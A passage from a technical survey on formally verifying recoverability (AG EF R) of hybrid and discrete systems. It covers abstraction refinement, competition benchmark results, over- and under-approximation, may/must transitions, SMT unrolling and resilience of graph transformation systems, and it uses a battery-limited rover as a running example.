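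The number of factors grows rapidly with this method. Cutting a set with one flat guard adds one continuous factor. Joining two sets keeps all their factors and adds one binary factor, plus two continuous factors for each factor kept. Suppose a set starts with two continuous factors and straddles one guard at each of five successive steps. If the tool never simplified the set, it would end up with 26,406 continuous and 31 binary factors, even though five cuts produce at most 32 pieces. Checking whether such a set contains a bad state also means searching over the binary factors, which is NP-hard in general. Xie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system with two variables and two modes over five steps.

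### Predicate abstraction and the refinement loop

A verifier can also over-approximate the model itself. Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, groups states by their answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. Each group becomes one state of a finite abstract model. The abstract model can move from one group to another if at least one real state in the first can move to one in the second, so every real path has an abstract counterpart.

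Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, finds suitable predicates by trial and error:

1. Build the abstract model from the current predicates.
2. Search it for a path to a bad state. If there is none, the real model is safe.
3. Otherwise, check whether the real model can follow that path. If it can, report the path as a counterexample.
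4. If it cannot, find out why, add a predicate that rules the path out, and start again.

For the rover that turns back at b = x + 2, the abstract model built from the predicates "x > 0" and "b > 0" contains a path to the bad state, Docked → Out → Back → Stranded. The path exists because some states in Back, such as x = 5 and b = 1, lead to an empty battery. But the real rover enters Back with b = x + 2, and the difference between b and x then stays the same, so b could only reach 0 at x = −2. The real rover therefore cannot follow this path. Adding the predicate "b ≥ x + 2" removes the path, since the predicate holds when the rover enters Back and remains true until it docks. The second search finds no path to Stranded, which completes the proof.

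Checking one path is much easier than checking them all. If all rates are constant and all conditions are linear, checking a path takes a single linear program, whose unknowns include the time the system spends in each mode. Bu and colleagues (2026) report on the part of the competition for such models and describe BACH, a tool that finds candidate paths in the graph of modes and checks each one this way. The refinement loop may never end, because reachability is undecidable. Each new predicate can also double the number of abstract states.

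### Property-directed reachability for hybrid systems

*Generalized Property-Directed Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Suenaga and Ishizawa, 2019) extends property-directed reachability, which the previous section described for finite models, to hybrid automata. The method maintains a sequence of frames. Frame i has one formula per mode and over-approximates the states reachable within i steps. A step is a flow followed by a jump, except that a run ends with a flow.

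As in the finite case, the procedure works backwards from a bad state and strengthens the frames when it shows that a state is unreachable. For the rover, it might first find the bad state x = 1, b = 0 in Back. To reach it, the rover must have entered Back with b = x − 1, which the turning rule forbids. The procedure could then add b ≥ x to the formula for Back, which excludes this state and many others. When a frame contains no more states than the one before it, that frame is an inductive invariant and proves safety.

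To handle flows, Suenaga and Ishizawa add a new kind of formula to the logic. It holds in a state if the differential equation leads from there to a state with some property φ while a second condition stays true along the way. In the rover's Back mode, when x ≥ 0, "the flow leads to x = 0 while b ≥ 0" simplifies to b ≥ x, the recovery region from the first section. For more complicated differential equations, simplifying such a formula can be very hard. The prototype is semi-automated and relies on hints from the user, and the procedure does not always terminate. Like the finite version, the procedure can help with AG EF R only if the verifier already has a formula for the recovery region.

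### What tools managed in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers the competition's linear models, on which only CORA and JuliaReach competed. The first five rows of the table come from this report and the last four from the nonlinear report. The table includes only tools that compute flowpipes, and each row is for the hardest version of a model unless otherwise noted.

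| Benchmark | Variables | Horizon | Time taken | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block, second-largest version | 125,000 | 40 time units | CORA 1,193 s | JuliaReach (solved in discrete time only, 3,180 s) |
| Randomly generated systems | 5,000 | bounded | CORA 27 s | JuliaReach |
| Car powertrain with loose gears | 51 | 2 s | JuliaReach 0.009 s; CORA 227 s | |
| Brake controller with 1,001 jumps, fixed timing | 4 and a clock | 0.1 s | JuliaReach 0.1 s; CORA 23 s | |
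| Spacecraft that may abort at any time in the first 240 minutes | 4 | 300 min | CORA 239 s | JuliaReach |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 time units | JuliaReach 0.4 s; CORA 571 s; DynIbex 1,028 s | Ariadne |
| Enzyme reactions | 7 | 20 time units | JuliaReach 0.9 s; CORA 248 s; Ariadne 299 s; DynIbex 1,820 s | |
| Spacecraft that may abort between minutes 120 and 150 | 4 | 200 min | CORA 37 s; JuliaReach 61 s; DynIbex 141 s | Ariadne |
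| Power grid after a fault | 15, with 27 algebraic equations | 5 s | CORA 299 s | Ariadne, DynIbex, JuliaReach |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The heat model is linear, has no jumps or disturbances, and is uncertain only in the initial temperature of the heated region. Its initial set is therefore a line segment in a space of 125,000 dimensions, and the tools only have to track the temperature at the centre of the block. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables, for which a dense matrix would take eight terabytes.

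The organisers generate the random benchmarks on the evaluation server, and developers do not see them beforehand. Developers often tune their tools for the known benchmarks, so the random ones better indicate what an ordinary user can expect. CORA solved all six sizes of random benchmark automatically, while JuliaReach got no result for systems with 500 or more variables.

Nearly all the benchmarks limit the time horizon, but recoverability has to hold for as long as the system runs. One exception is a platoon of three vehicles that repeatedly lose contact with each other. In a proof that took 162 seconds, CORA enlarged the set it had computed for time 50 by 1% and showed that the flowpipe later re-entered this larger set. After that the flowpipe could reach no new states, so the vehicles keep a safe distance forever.

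### What an enclosure proves about recoverability

Let F be an over-approximation of the reachable states and B an over-approximation of the recovery region. A tool can compute B by running the flowpipe backwards in time from R.

The system never enters a state outside F, so to prove AG EF R, a verifier only has to find a way back to R from each state in F.

A reachable state outside the over-approximation B refutes recoverability, because it must be a trap state. Suppose the rover's true recovery region is b ≥ x, and a tool computes the over-approximation b ≥ 0.9x. After driving outwards for 12 seconds, the free rover is at x = 12 with b = 8. This state is a trap, because 8 is less than 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. After 10.5 seconds, the rover is at x = 10.5 with b = 9.5. This state is also a trap, since b < x, but the tool cannot detect it because 9.5 is just above 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45.

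Two conditions apply to such a refutation:

- B has to cover ways back of every length. If a tool runs the flowpipe backwards for only T seconds, a state outside the result may still have a way back that takes longer. For the rover, 20 seconds is enough because the battery never lasts longer than that.
- The state has to be truly reachable, so it is not enough that it lies in F. The tool does not need to know the state exactly, however. If it encloses a single run and the whole enclosure lies outside B at some moment, then the real state at that moment is a trap.

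Over-approximation can also prove inevitable return, since this is a claim about all runs. If the enclosure at some moment lies entirely inside R, and no run ends before then, every run is in R at that moment. In the power-grid benchmark, for example, a fault cuts the power at one point of a 14-node grid for 0.03 seconds, and the tool has to show that the whole set of possible states later fits back inside the initial set. CORA proved this for a grid with 15 state variables and fixed control inputs.

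The same method does not work when the system only has to be able to return. Even if F lies entirely inside B, recoverability may fail, since some states may be in B only because of paths the real system cannot follow.

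## Why proving that a way back exists needs under-approximation

Suppose the rover's exact top speed is unknown, and a verifier uses 1.2 in the model to be safe. The real top speed is 1, so the model allows everything the real rover can do, which makes it an over-approximation. At x = 10 with b = 9, the rover in the model reaches the charger in about 8.3 seconds, before its battery runs out. The real rover would need 10 seconds, so its battery runs out one unit short of the charger. The verifier would therefore call this state recoverable, although it is a trap.

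The mistake follows from what the property claims:

1. EF R holds in a state if at least one path from it leads to R.
2. An over-approximate model contains every real path and perhaps some unreal ones.
3. The path that makes EF R true in the model may be one of the unreal ones.
4. EF R can therefore hold in the model and fail in the real system.

Conditions on single runs do not have this problem, because extra paths only make them harder to satisfy. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) studies how the truth of branching-time formulas changes as a verifier refines a model. Refinement can change AG EF R from true to false, because the coarser model may hide a trap by including paths to R that the real system lacks. It can also change the formula from false to true, because the coarser model may include a path from the start to a trap that the real system never reaches.

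*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. This is the right requirement for a specification such as "the rover never enters the crater". If the specification is recoverability, the verifier also needs a guarantee that the ways back in the model exist in the real world.

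An under-approximation provides that guarantee. If the model's top speed is 0.8, the real rover can follow every path in the model, because the rover can also drive at 0.8. The table shows which states have a way home at each top speed.

| Top speed in the model | States with a way home | x = 10, b = 9 | x = 10, b = 11 | x = 10, b = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | b ≥ x/1.2 | yes (wrong) | yes | yes |
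| 1 (the real rover) | b ≥ x | no | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | b ≥ 1.25x | no (not certified) | no (not certified) | yes |

With the slow model, the verifier correctly certifies b = 12.5 but does not certify b = 11, even though the real rover could get home from there with one unit to spare. A state without a certificate is therefore not necessarily a trap.

The slow model is not enough on its own to check the whole formula AG EF R, because it leaves out states that the real rover can reach. For example, the real rover can drive to x = 12 with b = 8 and strand itself there. At 0.8 units per second, it would have covered only 9.6 units by the time b fell to 8, so a verifier using the slow model would never examine that state.

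### Combining an outer and an inner set

Let F again be an over-approximation of the reachable states, and let U be an under-approximation of the recovery region. If F lies inside U, then

> reachable states ⊆ F ⊆ U ⊆ recovery region,

and AG EF R holds.

The previous section followed a rover that turns back as soon as b = x + 2. Its reachable states away from the charger all have x ≤ 9 and b ≥ x + 2. The result of the test depends on how precisely the tool computes each set:

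| F | U | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-second boxes | b ≥ x/0.9 | Fails: F contains x = 5, b = 5, which the rover never reaches |
| x ≤ 9 and b ≥ x + 2 | b ≥ x/0.8 | Fails: the rover turns back at x = 9, b = 11, but U requires 11.25 |
| x ≤ 9 and b ≥ x + 2 | b ≥ x/0.9 | Passes |

When the test fails, the tool can report a state s that is in F but not in U. The next step depends on two facts about s.

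| Can the system reach s? | Does s have a way back? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | s is a trap, and the property fails |
| Yes | Yes | U is too small |
| No | No | F is too large |
| No | Yes | Shrinking F or enlarging U can remove the alarm |

A verifier can look for a real path from s to R and, if it finds one, add s and its surroundings to U. It can also look for a real path from the start to s. If it finds one, and s lies outside an over-approximation of the recovery region, then s is a trap. If neither search succeeds, the verifier has to refine F or U and repeat the test, possibly forever.

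Refinement is unlikely to succeed if the system has no margin. The careful rover can reach states with b exactly equal to x, which lie on the edge of its recovery region. A model with any top speed below 1 leaves those states out of the region, so the test fails at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, although the rover can always get home. The rover that turns back two units earlier passes at 0.9.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, propose a similar test for systems that a neural network controls. They split the time horizon in two, and compute an over-approximation forwards from the initial states for the first part and an under-approximation backwards from the goal for the second. If the forward set lies inside the backward set at the time where the two parts meet, every run reaches the goal. Proving AG EF R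 requires more, because F has to cover the reachable states at every moment of the run.

### May and must transitions

A verifier can also combine over- and under-approximation in one finite model. As in predicate abstraction, it divides the states into groups, but it now draws two kinds of arrow:

- A *may* arrow leads from group A to group B if at least one state in A can move to a state in B.
- A *must* arrow leads from A to B if every state in A can move to some state in B.

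Every must arrow is also a may arrow. Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced modal transition systems, which have both kinds of arrow, in 1988.

May arrows over-approximate the real behaviour and must arrows under-approximate it. As *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) explains, a verifier uses must arrows to prove that a path exists and may arrows to prove something about all paths. To refute a claim, it uses them the other way round. For AG EF R, this gives three possible answers:

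- **True** if every group that the start can reach by may arrows has a path of must arrows to R.
- **False** if must arrows lead from the start to a group that has no path of may arrows to R.
- **Unknown** otherwise.

Four groups are enough to show all three answers for the rover. The boundaries come from the slow and fast models above.

| Group | States | Must arrows to | May arrows only to |
|---|---|---|---|
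| Home | At the charger, fully charged | Green | |
| Green | b ≥ x/0.8, away from the charger | Home, Amber | |
| Amber | b at least x/1.2 but below x/0.8 | Red | Home, Green |
| Red | b < x/1.2 | | |

The arrows show the free rover's transitions. From any Green state, the rover can drive home or wait until its charge falls into the Amber range. From any Amber state, it can wait until it is in Red, but it can drive home only if b ≥ x. No arrow leaves Red. R contains only Home, so EF R is true in Home and Green, false in Red and unknown in Amber.

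The answer for AG EF R depends on which rover the verifier checks:

- **The free rover: false.** Must arrows lead from Home through Green and Amber to Red, which has no way back. The verifier can conclude this without knowing which Amber states are traps.
- **The careful rover, which moves only to states with b ≥ x: unknown.** It cannot enter Red, but it can reach Amber, which has only may arrows to Home and Green.
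- **A rover that moves only to states with b ≥ 1.25x: true.** It never leaves Home and Green, and a must arrow leads from Green to Home.

To settle the unknown case, the verifier can split Amber at b = x. The upper part has a must arrow to Home because every state in it can get home. The careful rover never enters the lower part, so the answer is now "true". Onderka and Ratschan also use three-valued refinement to check properties such as the recovery of the landing gear.

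Splitting a group can also lose information. Suppose each site in a group has a road to only one of two chargers, some to the eastern one and others to the western one. If both chargers are in one group, a must arrow leads to it from the group of sites. If the verifier puts the chargers in separate groups, no must arrow leads to either. The answer changes from "true" to "unknown", although the model has become more detailed. Sharon Shoham and Orna Grumberg solved this problem in 2004 by letting a must arrow point to several groups at once, meaning that every state in the original group can move into at least one of them.

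Later work applies the same idea to what agents can achieve. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) uses must-transitions to under-approximate agents' strategic abilities and may-transitions to over-approximate them. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) shows how to write such a model with one kind of transition, whose value is true, unknown or false.

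### Running a boundary backwards

For continuous systems, under-approximations are usually harder to compute than over-approximations. Xue, She and Easwaran give this as the main reason researchers have studied them much less.

If a system ẋ = f(x) has no inputs, a verifier can run it backwards. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* that the states that flow into R are those that the reversed system ẋ = −f(x) reaches from R. The verifier then needs an under-approximation, which is a set that contains only states the reversed system reaches. It can use a short time horizon, because any way back it finds is real, even if it misses longer ones.

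A tool cannot just compute a flowpipe and shrink it by a guessed amount. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, use the boundary of the set to find out how far to shrink it. For each time step, their method does the following:

1. Split the boundary of the current set into small pieces.
2. Enclose the places to which the whole set and each boundary piece flow.
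3. Shrink the enclosure of the whole set until it touches none of the enclosures of the boundary pieces.
4. Run the centre of the shrunken set backwards in time and check that it came from inside the original set.

The flow carries the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. The shrunken set is connected and does not touch the image's boundary, so it lies entirely inside or outside the image. If its centre is the image of a point inside the original set, all of the shrunken set lies inside the image.

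The coasting rover from the previous section, with v̇ = −v², shows the method in one dimension. Suppose its speed starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The boundary consists of these two values, and a tool might enclose the speeds they become after 0.1 seconds in the intervals 0.824 to 0.828 and 0.989 to 0.993. The shrunken set could then be the interval from 0.829 to 0.988. Its centre, 0.9085, came from a speed of about 0.999, inside the original interval. The rover can therefore reach every speed from 0.829 to 0.988. The exact range is about 0.826 to 0.991.

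In higher dimensions, handling the boundary takes most of the computation. A 12-dimensional box has 24 flat faces, but a 12-dimensional zonotope with 24 generators can have about five million. Shrinking a zonotope often removes generators, which helps limit the number of faces.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on seven nonlinear systems with 2 to 12 variables. It took 2 to 236 seconds, compared with 37 to 1,835 seconds for the method in CORA. For the largest system, a model of 12 tanks, the computed set was at least 77% as wide as the simulated reachable set along every axis, compared with 56% for CORA. When they extended the time horizons, CORA produced no result for any of the seven systems. Ren and colleagues' method still produced results, in 63 to 463 seconds, but for one system the width fell to 41%.

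### Existence tests with intervals

A verifier can also prove reachability without following a boundary. Suppose a continuous function f has a slope of at least m everywhere between c − r and c + r, where m is positive. Then f(c + r) is at least f(c) + mr, and f(c − r) is at most f(c) − mr. By the intermediate value theorem, f takes every value from f(c) − mr to f(c) + mr. If the slope is also at most M, all values of f on this interval lie between f(c) − Mr and f(c) + Mr.

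If the coasting rover starts at speed v, its speed after 0.1 seconds is f(v) = v/(1 + 0.1v). For v from 0.9 to 1.1, the slope of f is between 0.811 and 0.842, and f(1) is about 0.909. These values give an inner interval from 0.828 to 0.990 and an outer one from 0.824 to 0.994.

With several variables, checking each coordinate separately doesn't show which points the system can reach. For example, if an input a between −1 and 1 produces the point (a, a), each coordinate can take every value from −1 to 1, but the system never reaches (1, −1). In *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, Goubault and Putot (2023) therefore solve a modified problem for each coordinate, designed so that the answers together guarantee an inner approximation.

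Outer and inner approximations also treat the error in a Taylor model differently. This error has known bounds but an unknown value. A state counts as reachable in an outer approximation if *some* error within the bounds would make it reachable, but in an inner approximation it must be reachable for *every* such error, because the error reflects uncertainty in the analysis and the system cannot choose it.

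Goubault and Putot compared this approach with quantifier elimination, an exact method for polynomial formulas. On a simple vehicle with three state variables and one control period of half a second, the exact method timed out. It solved the problem separately for each variable, in 17 seconds or less, but those answers do not prove that the vehicle can reach a given combination of the three values.

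If a controller already fixes every action, the verifier can use over-approximation to check a guessed set. Akinwande and colleagues first compute a box that contains every state from which the system moves into the target, then look for the largest scaled-down copy of the box whose over-approximated next states all lie in the target. Every state in that copy therefore leads to the target. *BURNS* (2025) takes a related idea from image classification. If a classifier labels every image in a region around a photograph "cat", that region is an under-approximation of all the images it labels "cat". Over-approximation is sound when the controller is fixed because the claim is about everything that controller may do. A later section examines recovery policies supplied in advance for the same reason.

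### Polynomial optimisation

Another approach is to search for a polynomial V such that every state with V at or below some level flows into R. Take a cart in a dip that moves according to ẋ = −x + x³, and let R contain the positions with |x| ≤ 0.1. Carts that start with |x| < 1 roll back towards 0, while those that start further out roll away. With V = x², the rate of change is

> V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴.

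To prove that V shrinks wherever V ≤ 0.9, a program can look for an identity such as

> −V̇ = 2x²(0.9 − x²) + 0.2x².

Wherever x² ≤ 0.9, the first term on the right is at least 0, so V shrinks at a rate of at least 0.2V. V therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.01 within 22.5 seconds, bringing the cart into R. This certifies every position with |x| up to about 0.949, close to the true limit of 1.

The program finds such identities by writing the unknown parts as sums of squares of polynomials, which are never negative. If V is fixed, this is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (2012) gives a sequence of convex problems whose inner approximations converge to the set of states that reach a target at a given time. Yin, Arcak and colleagues (2019), in *Backward Reachability for Polynomial Systems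 on A Finite Horizon*, also search for a controller. This makes the problem nonconvex, so they split it into tractable parts and solve them in turn.

The size of these problems grows quickly with the number of variables. A proof that uses squares of degree-4 polynomials involves a matrix with 70 rows for 4 variables, 1,820 for 12 and 10,626 for 20. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) tests a faster solver for the nonconvex case, but its examples of this kind have only two and four state variables.

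### Sorting cells into three classes

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, divide the state space into cells and compute, for each cell, a lower and an upper bound on a value that is positive exactly when the controller can bring the system to the target safely. For the lower bound, the controller chooses the best action, but the system lands in the worst cell that action might lead to. For the upper bound, it lands in the best one. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell has a safe way to the target. If the controller has finitely many actions and the upper bound is zero or negative, no state in the cell has one. The algorithm splits the remaining cells in half along their longest side and repeats.

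The method analysed a three-dimensional car model in under 3 seconds, using a uniform grid of 1.7 million cells. ROCS 2.0 took 18 seconds or 1,443 seconds, depending on its resolution, and certified less of the recovery region in both cases. The adaptive version of the method classified between 88% and 97.7% of the state space for systems with two to four variables. For a bicycle model with five variables, it had classified only 11.5% when it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 GB.

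The table below compares the run times of different methods. The two rows for the walking robot come from *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026), which quotes them from earlier work. The systems, computers and exact questions differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | System | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear set operations (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | Platoon of trucks, target reached exactly at 2 s | 999 | 45 s |
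| Linear set operations (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | Platoon of trucks, target reached at any time up to 2 s | 300 | 22 s |
| Boundary method (Ren and colleagues) | Tanks | 12 | 236 s |
| Adaptive cells (Tabbara and colleagues) | Vehicle with controlled acceleration in a plane | 4 | 1,910 s |
| Sum-of-squares optimisation | Walking robot | 4 | 17.7 min |
| Hamilton–Jacobi equation | Walking robot | 4 | about 36 h |

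The Hamilton–Jacobi method solves a partial differential equation on a grid, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Linear systems are much easier because a tool can compute the effects of the starting state, the controls and the disturbances separately and then add them.

### Choices and unknowns

A model can branch because the recovering party has a choice, because the environment does something unpredictable, or because the modeller does not know the value of a parameter. EF R treats all these branches alike, as in the first section's example of the rover behind the gate.

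Suppose a rover must be within 1 unit of a dock's centre in exactly 2 seconds. It can move up to 2 units in that time, and the wind can push it up to 0.6 units either way. If the verifier treats the wind as if the rover could choose it, it will certify every starting position within 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6 units of the centre. But from 3 units away, the rover can only just get within 1 unit of the centre under its own power, and an unfavourable wind would leave it outside that range.

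Wetzlinger and Althoff compute the states from which a controller can reach the target whatever the disturbance does. For each moment, their algorithm removes from the target every point a disturbance could push out of it. It then adds the distance the controls can cover and runs the result backwards in time. For the rover, this gives 1 − 0.6 + 2 = 2.4 units. When the algorithm cannot compute the two effects exactly, it overestimates the disturbance and underestimates the controls, so the result remains an under-approximation. Wind that reacts to the rover's moves turns the problem into a game, which a later section covers.

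Unknown parameters can cause the same mistake. Suppose a rover uses charge at a constant rate, which the modeller knows only to be between 0.9 and 1.2 units per second. If the model lets the rate vary within this range, EF R holds at x = 10 with b = 11, because there is a path on which the rate stays at 0.9. But a rover whose rate is 1.2 needs 12 units and would be stranded. The modeller can fix this by making the rate part of the state, so that it differs between starting states but never changes along a path. AG EF R then requires a way back for every possible rate, so the rover has to keep b ≥ 1.2x.

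This still allows the way back to depend on a value that the rover does not know. For example, the charger may be 10 units to the east or 10 units to the west, and the rover may have 12 units of charge. A way back exists in either case, so EF R holds. But if the rover cannot find out where the charger is and guesses wrong, it will end up 20 units from the charger with 2 units of charge left. The verifier therefore has to check whether one plan works for every possible value, unless the rover can measure the value in time. Goubault and Putot's method can specify which values the controls may depend on, for example the starting state but not later disturbances.

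## Bounded recoverability and SMT unrolling

A verifier can use a solver to search directly for a real recovery path if it limits the path's length. Bounded recoverability sets two limits. The exposure depth m is the number of steps the system may take from the start before the verifier checks whether it can still recover. The recovery length k is the number of steps the recovery path may take. Once both are fixed, the verifier can unroll the system by writing out every step in one finite formula, then pass the formula to a SAT or SMT solver.

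A SAT solver picks a value for one Boolean variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it has assigned every variable or reached a contradiction. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new condition that rules out the same conflict elsewhere, then backtracks. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts conditions on numbers. Its SAT part chooses which conditions should hold, and its arithmetic part checks whether they can hold together. For example, b ≥ x, x ≥ 12 and b ≤ 8 cannot all be true, so the solver rules out that combination.

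### The unrolled formulas

Let I(s) mean that s is the start state, T(s, t) that the model can step from s to t, and R(s) that s is in the recovery set. A state s has a way back of at most k steps if this formula is true:

> E<sub>k</sub>(s) = ∃ t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>k</sub>: T(s, t<sub>1</sub>) ∧ T(t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) ∧ … ∧ T(t<sub>k−1</sub>, t<sub>k</sub>) ∧ (R(s) ∨ R(t<sub>1</sub>) ∨ … ∨ R(t<sub>k</sub>))

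The formula's only quantifier is "there exists", and solvers can answer questions of that form. For example, if k = 3 and the grid rover is at x = 3 with b = 5, the solver can return the path (2, 4), (1, 3), (0, 2), where each pair is (x, b).

Bounded recoverability needs a way back from every state within m steps of the start:

> ∀ s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>m</sub>: I(s<sub>0</sub>) ∧ T′(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ T′(s<sub>m−1</sub>, s<sub>m</sub>) → E<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>m</sub>)

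Here T′ allows the same steps as T, plus a zero-cost step that stays in the current state, so the formula also covers paths with fewer than m steps.

The formula contains m + 1 + k copies of the state. For one grid rover with m = 11 and k = 10, that is 22 copies of 10 bits each, plus auxiliary variables for the arithmetic. Ten rovers have 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joint states, but the copies need only 2,200 bits. Unrolling avoids listing every joint state, but the solver may still need exponential time.

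Checking one state is NP-complete if k is written in unary, because a path to R is then a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Checking all states is complete for Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, the class of questions of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test", where x and y are short and the test takes polynomial time. Any such question can be encoded as a model that picks x in its first step, keeps it fixed, and picks a new y in every later step. If R contains the states where y passes the test for x, the model is recoverable exactly when every x has a suitable y. A single step can set many variables, so the problem is this hard even for m = 1 and k = 2.

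### What the two bounds do to the rover

The free grid rover starts at the charger with b = 20. Within ten steps it can reach 66 states, and it can get home from all of them. At m = 11 two traps appear. One is x = 11, b = 9, which the rover reaches by driving straight out, and the other is x = 10, b = 9, which it reaches by waiting once on the way. Every reachable state from which the rover can still get home is within 10 units of the charger, so k = 10 is enough for all of them.

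The table shows how many states have no way home of at most k steps, and how many of those are really traps.

| m | k | States checked | Without a way home in k steps | Real traps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 66 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 78 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 231 | 114 | 110 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 231 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

If k is too small, the verifier raises false alarms. With k = 8, it flags the state x = 10, b = 10, even though the rover has exactly enough charge for the ten steps it needs. If m is too small, the verifier misses traps. For example, it passes the free rover at m = 10.

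Missing a trap is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A false alarm identifies a particular state, which an engineer can examine or test again with a larger k, whereas a missed trap leaves nothing to examine. The results for small m also show no sign of the problem. The smallest k that works is m itself up to m = 10, but no k works at m = 11.

For a model with N states, setting both bounds to N − 1 rules out both errors, but this is rarely practical. One grid rover would need 881 copies of the state, which a solver might manage, but ten rovers would need more than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

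### Solving a formula with both quantifiers

To refute bounded recoverability, a solver has to find a reachable state from which *every* path of k steps fails to reach R. An ordinary SAT solver cannot search for such a state directly, but it can search for one in a loop called counterexample-guided instantiation. The loop works best if the formula describes a path back to R as a sequence of the recovering party's actions, because the same sequence may work from many states.

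1. Ask the solver for a state that the system can reach within m steps.
2. Ask it for a sequence of at most k actions that leads from that state to R. If there is none, report the state.
3. Otherwise, work out all the states from which the same actions lead to R, and exclude them.
4. Ask for a reachable state that is not yet excluded, and go back to step 2. If none is left, the property holds for these bounds.

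For the free rover with m = 10 and k = 10, the solver might first return x = 4, b = 12, where driving closer four times leads home. The same plan works wherever x ≤ 4 and b ≥ x, so the verifier excludes all those states. Next the solver might return x = 10, b = 10. Driving closer ten times works wherever x ≤ 10 and b ≥ x, which covers all the remaining states, so the loop ends after two rounds. Excluding only one state per round would take 66 rounds. With m = 11, the solver would then find a state such as x = 11, b = 9, for which no plan works. The rover's battery is empty after nine steps there, so a larger k would not help and the state is certainly a trap.

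The loop may never end with real-valued variables, since each plan might cover only some of the remaining states. Another method is quantifier elimination, which computes an equivalent formula without the inner quantifier. For the rover, it turns "some driving time gets the rover home before its battery runs out" into b ≥ x. The verifier then only has to look for a reachable state that violates this condition. Elimination always works for linear conditions on real numbers, and Tarski's method extends it to polynomials. But the standard algorithm for polynomials takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

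### Replacing the exposure depth with an invariant

A verifier can remove the bound m if it has an invariant J. It then checks three formulas:

> I(s) → J(s)
>
> J(s) ∧ T(s, t) → J(t)
>
> J(s) → E<sub>k</sub>(s)

The first two formulas prove that J holds however long the system runs, and the third proves that every state satisfying J can reach R within k steps. Together they prove AG EF R with no limit on the exposure depth. Only the third formula mixes the two quantifiers, and it contains k + 1 copies of the state instead of m + 1 + k.

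For the careful rover, J can be "b ≥ x and x + b ≤ 20". J holds when the rover is at the charger with a full battery. The rover's rule preserves b ≥ x, and no move away from the charger increases x + b. The two conditions imply x ≤ 10, so the third check succeeds with k = 10.

A looser invariant may need a larger k. If J were only b ≥ x, it would include the state x = 20, b = 20. The rover never reaches that state, but the third check would fail for every k below 20. A failed check may therefore mean only that J is too loose.

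### Resilience in graph transformation systems

For some models with infinitely many states, an algorithm can handle an unlimited exposure depth exactly. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* studies models whose states are graphs and whose rules replace one small piece of a graph with another. Its *explicit resilience problem* is to decide, given a start state, a condition BAD, a condition SAFE and a number k, whether every BAD state reachable from the start state has a path of at most k steps to a SAFE state. The *bounded resilience problem* is to decide whether any such k exists.

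Both are undecidable in general. If no state counts as SAFE, the system is resilient exactly when it never reaches a BAD state, so an algorithm for resilience would also decide reachability.

Recoverability questions become decidable if larger states can always imitate smaller ones step by step, as in Petri nets, where extra tokens never block a transition. The order on states must also be a well-quasi-order, which means that in every infinite sequence of states, some state is no larger than a later one. Graphs ordered by inclusion satisfy both conditions if the length of their paths is bounded. SAFE must require that certain pieces are present, so that adding more never makes a safe state unsafe. Removing pieces from a state in BAD must leave it in BAD.

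Under these conditions the verifier only has to check the smallest reachable BAD states, because any larger one can recover in the same way. There are finitely many of these, and the method assumes that the verifier has a list of the smallest reachable states. The algorithm starts with the SAFE states and extends them backwards one step at a time, storing only the smallest members of each set. If the set first contains all the smallest BAD states after k rounds, k is the minimum recovery length. If a round adds nothing new before that, no k is enough. One of the two must eventually happen, because under a well-quasi-order such sets cannot keep growing forever.

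The paper tests a prototype on a supply chain with a production site, a warehouse and two shops. Customers buy products, and accidents destroy stock in the warehouse. SAFE means the warehouse and both shops each have at least one product. A simple plan restores this from any situation in 17 steps, but the prototype found that 6 are always enough. Five are too few when, for instance, one shop holds three products and everywhere else is empty. In a second example, the system builds connections between two places while the environment deletes them, and the minimum is 13 steps.

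These counts include the environment's steps, and the path back may use whichever of those steps help the system recover. The result is therefore a bounded form of EF and does not guarantee recovery against an opponent.

For Petri nets, an algorithm can compute the list of smallest reachable states. Without such an algorithm, a verifier can use the states reachable within m steps. The smallest k that works for those states is a lower bound on the true minimum. This bound rises as m grows and eventually reaches the true minimum, but the verifier cannot generally tell when it has. For some systems, a larger set that contains all reachable states also provides an upper bound.

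### Limiting time instead of steps

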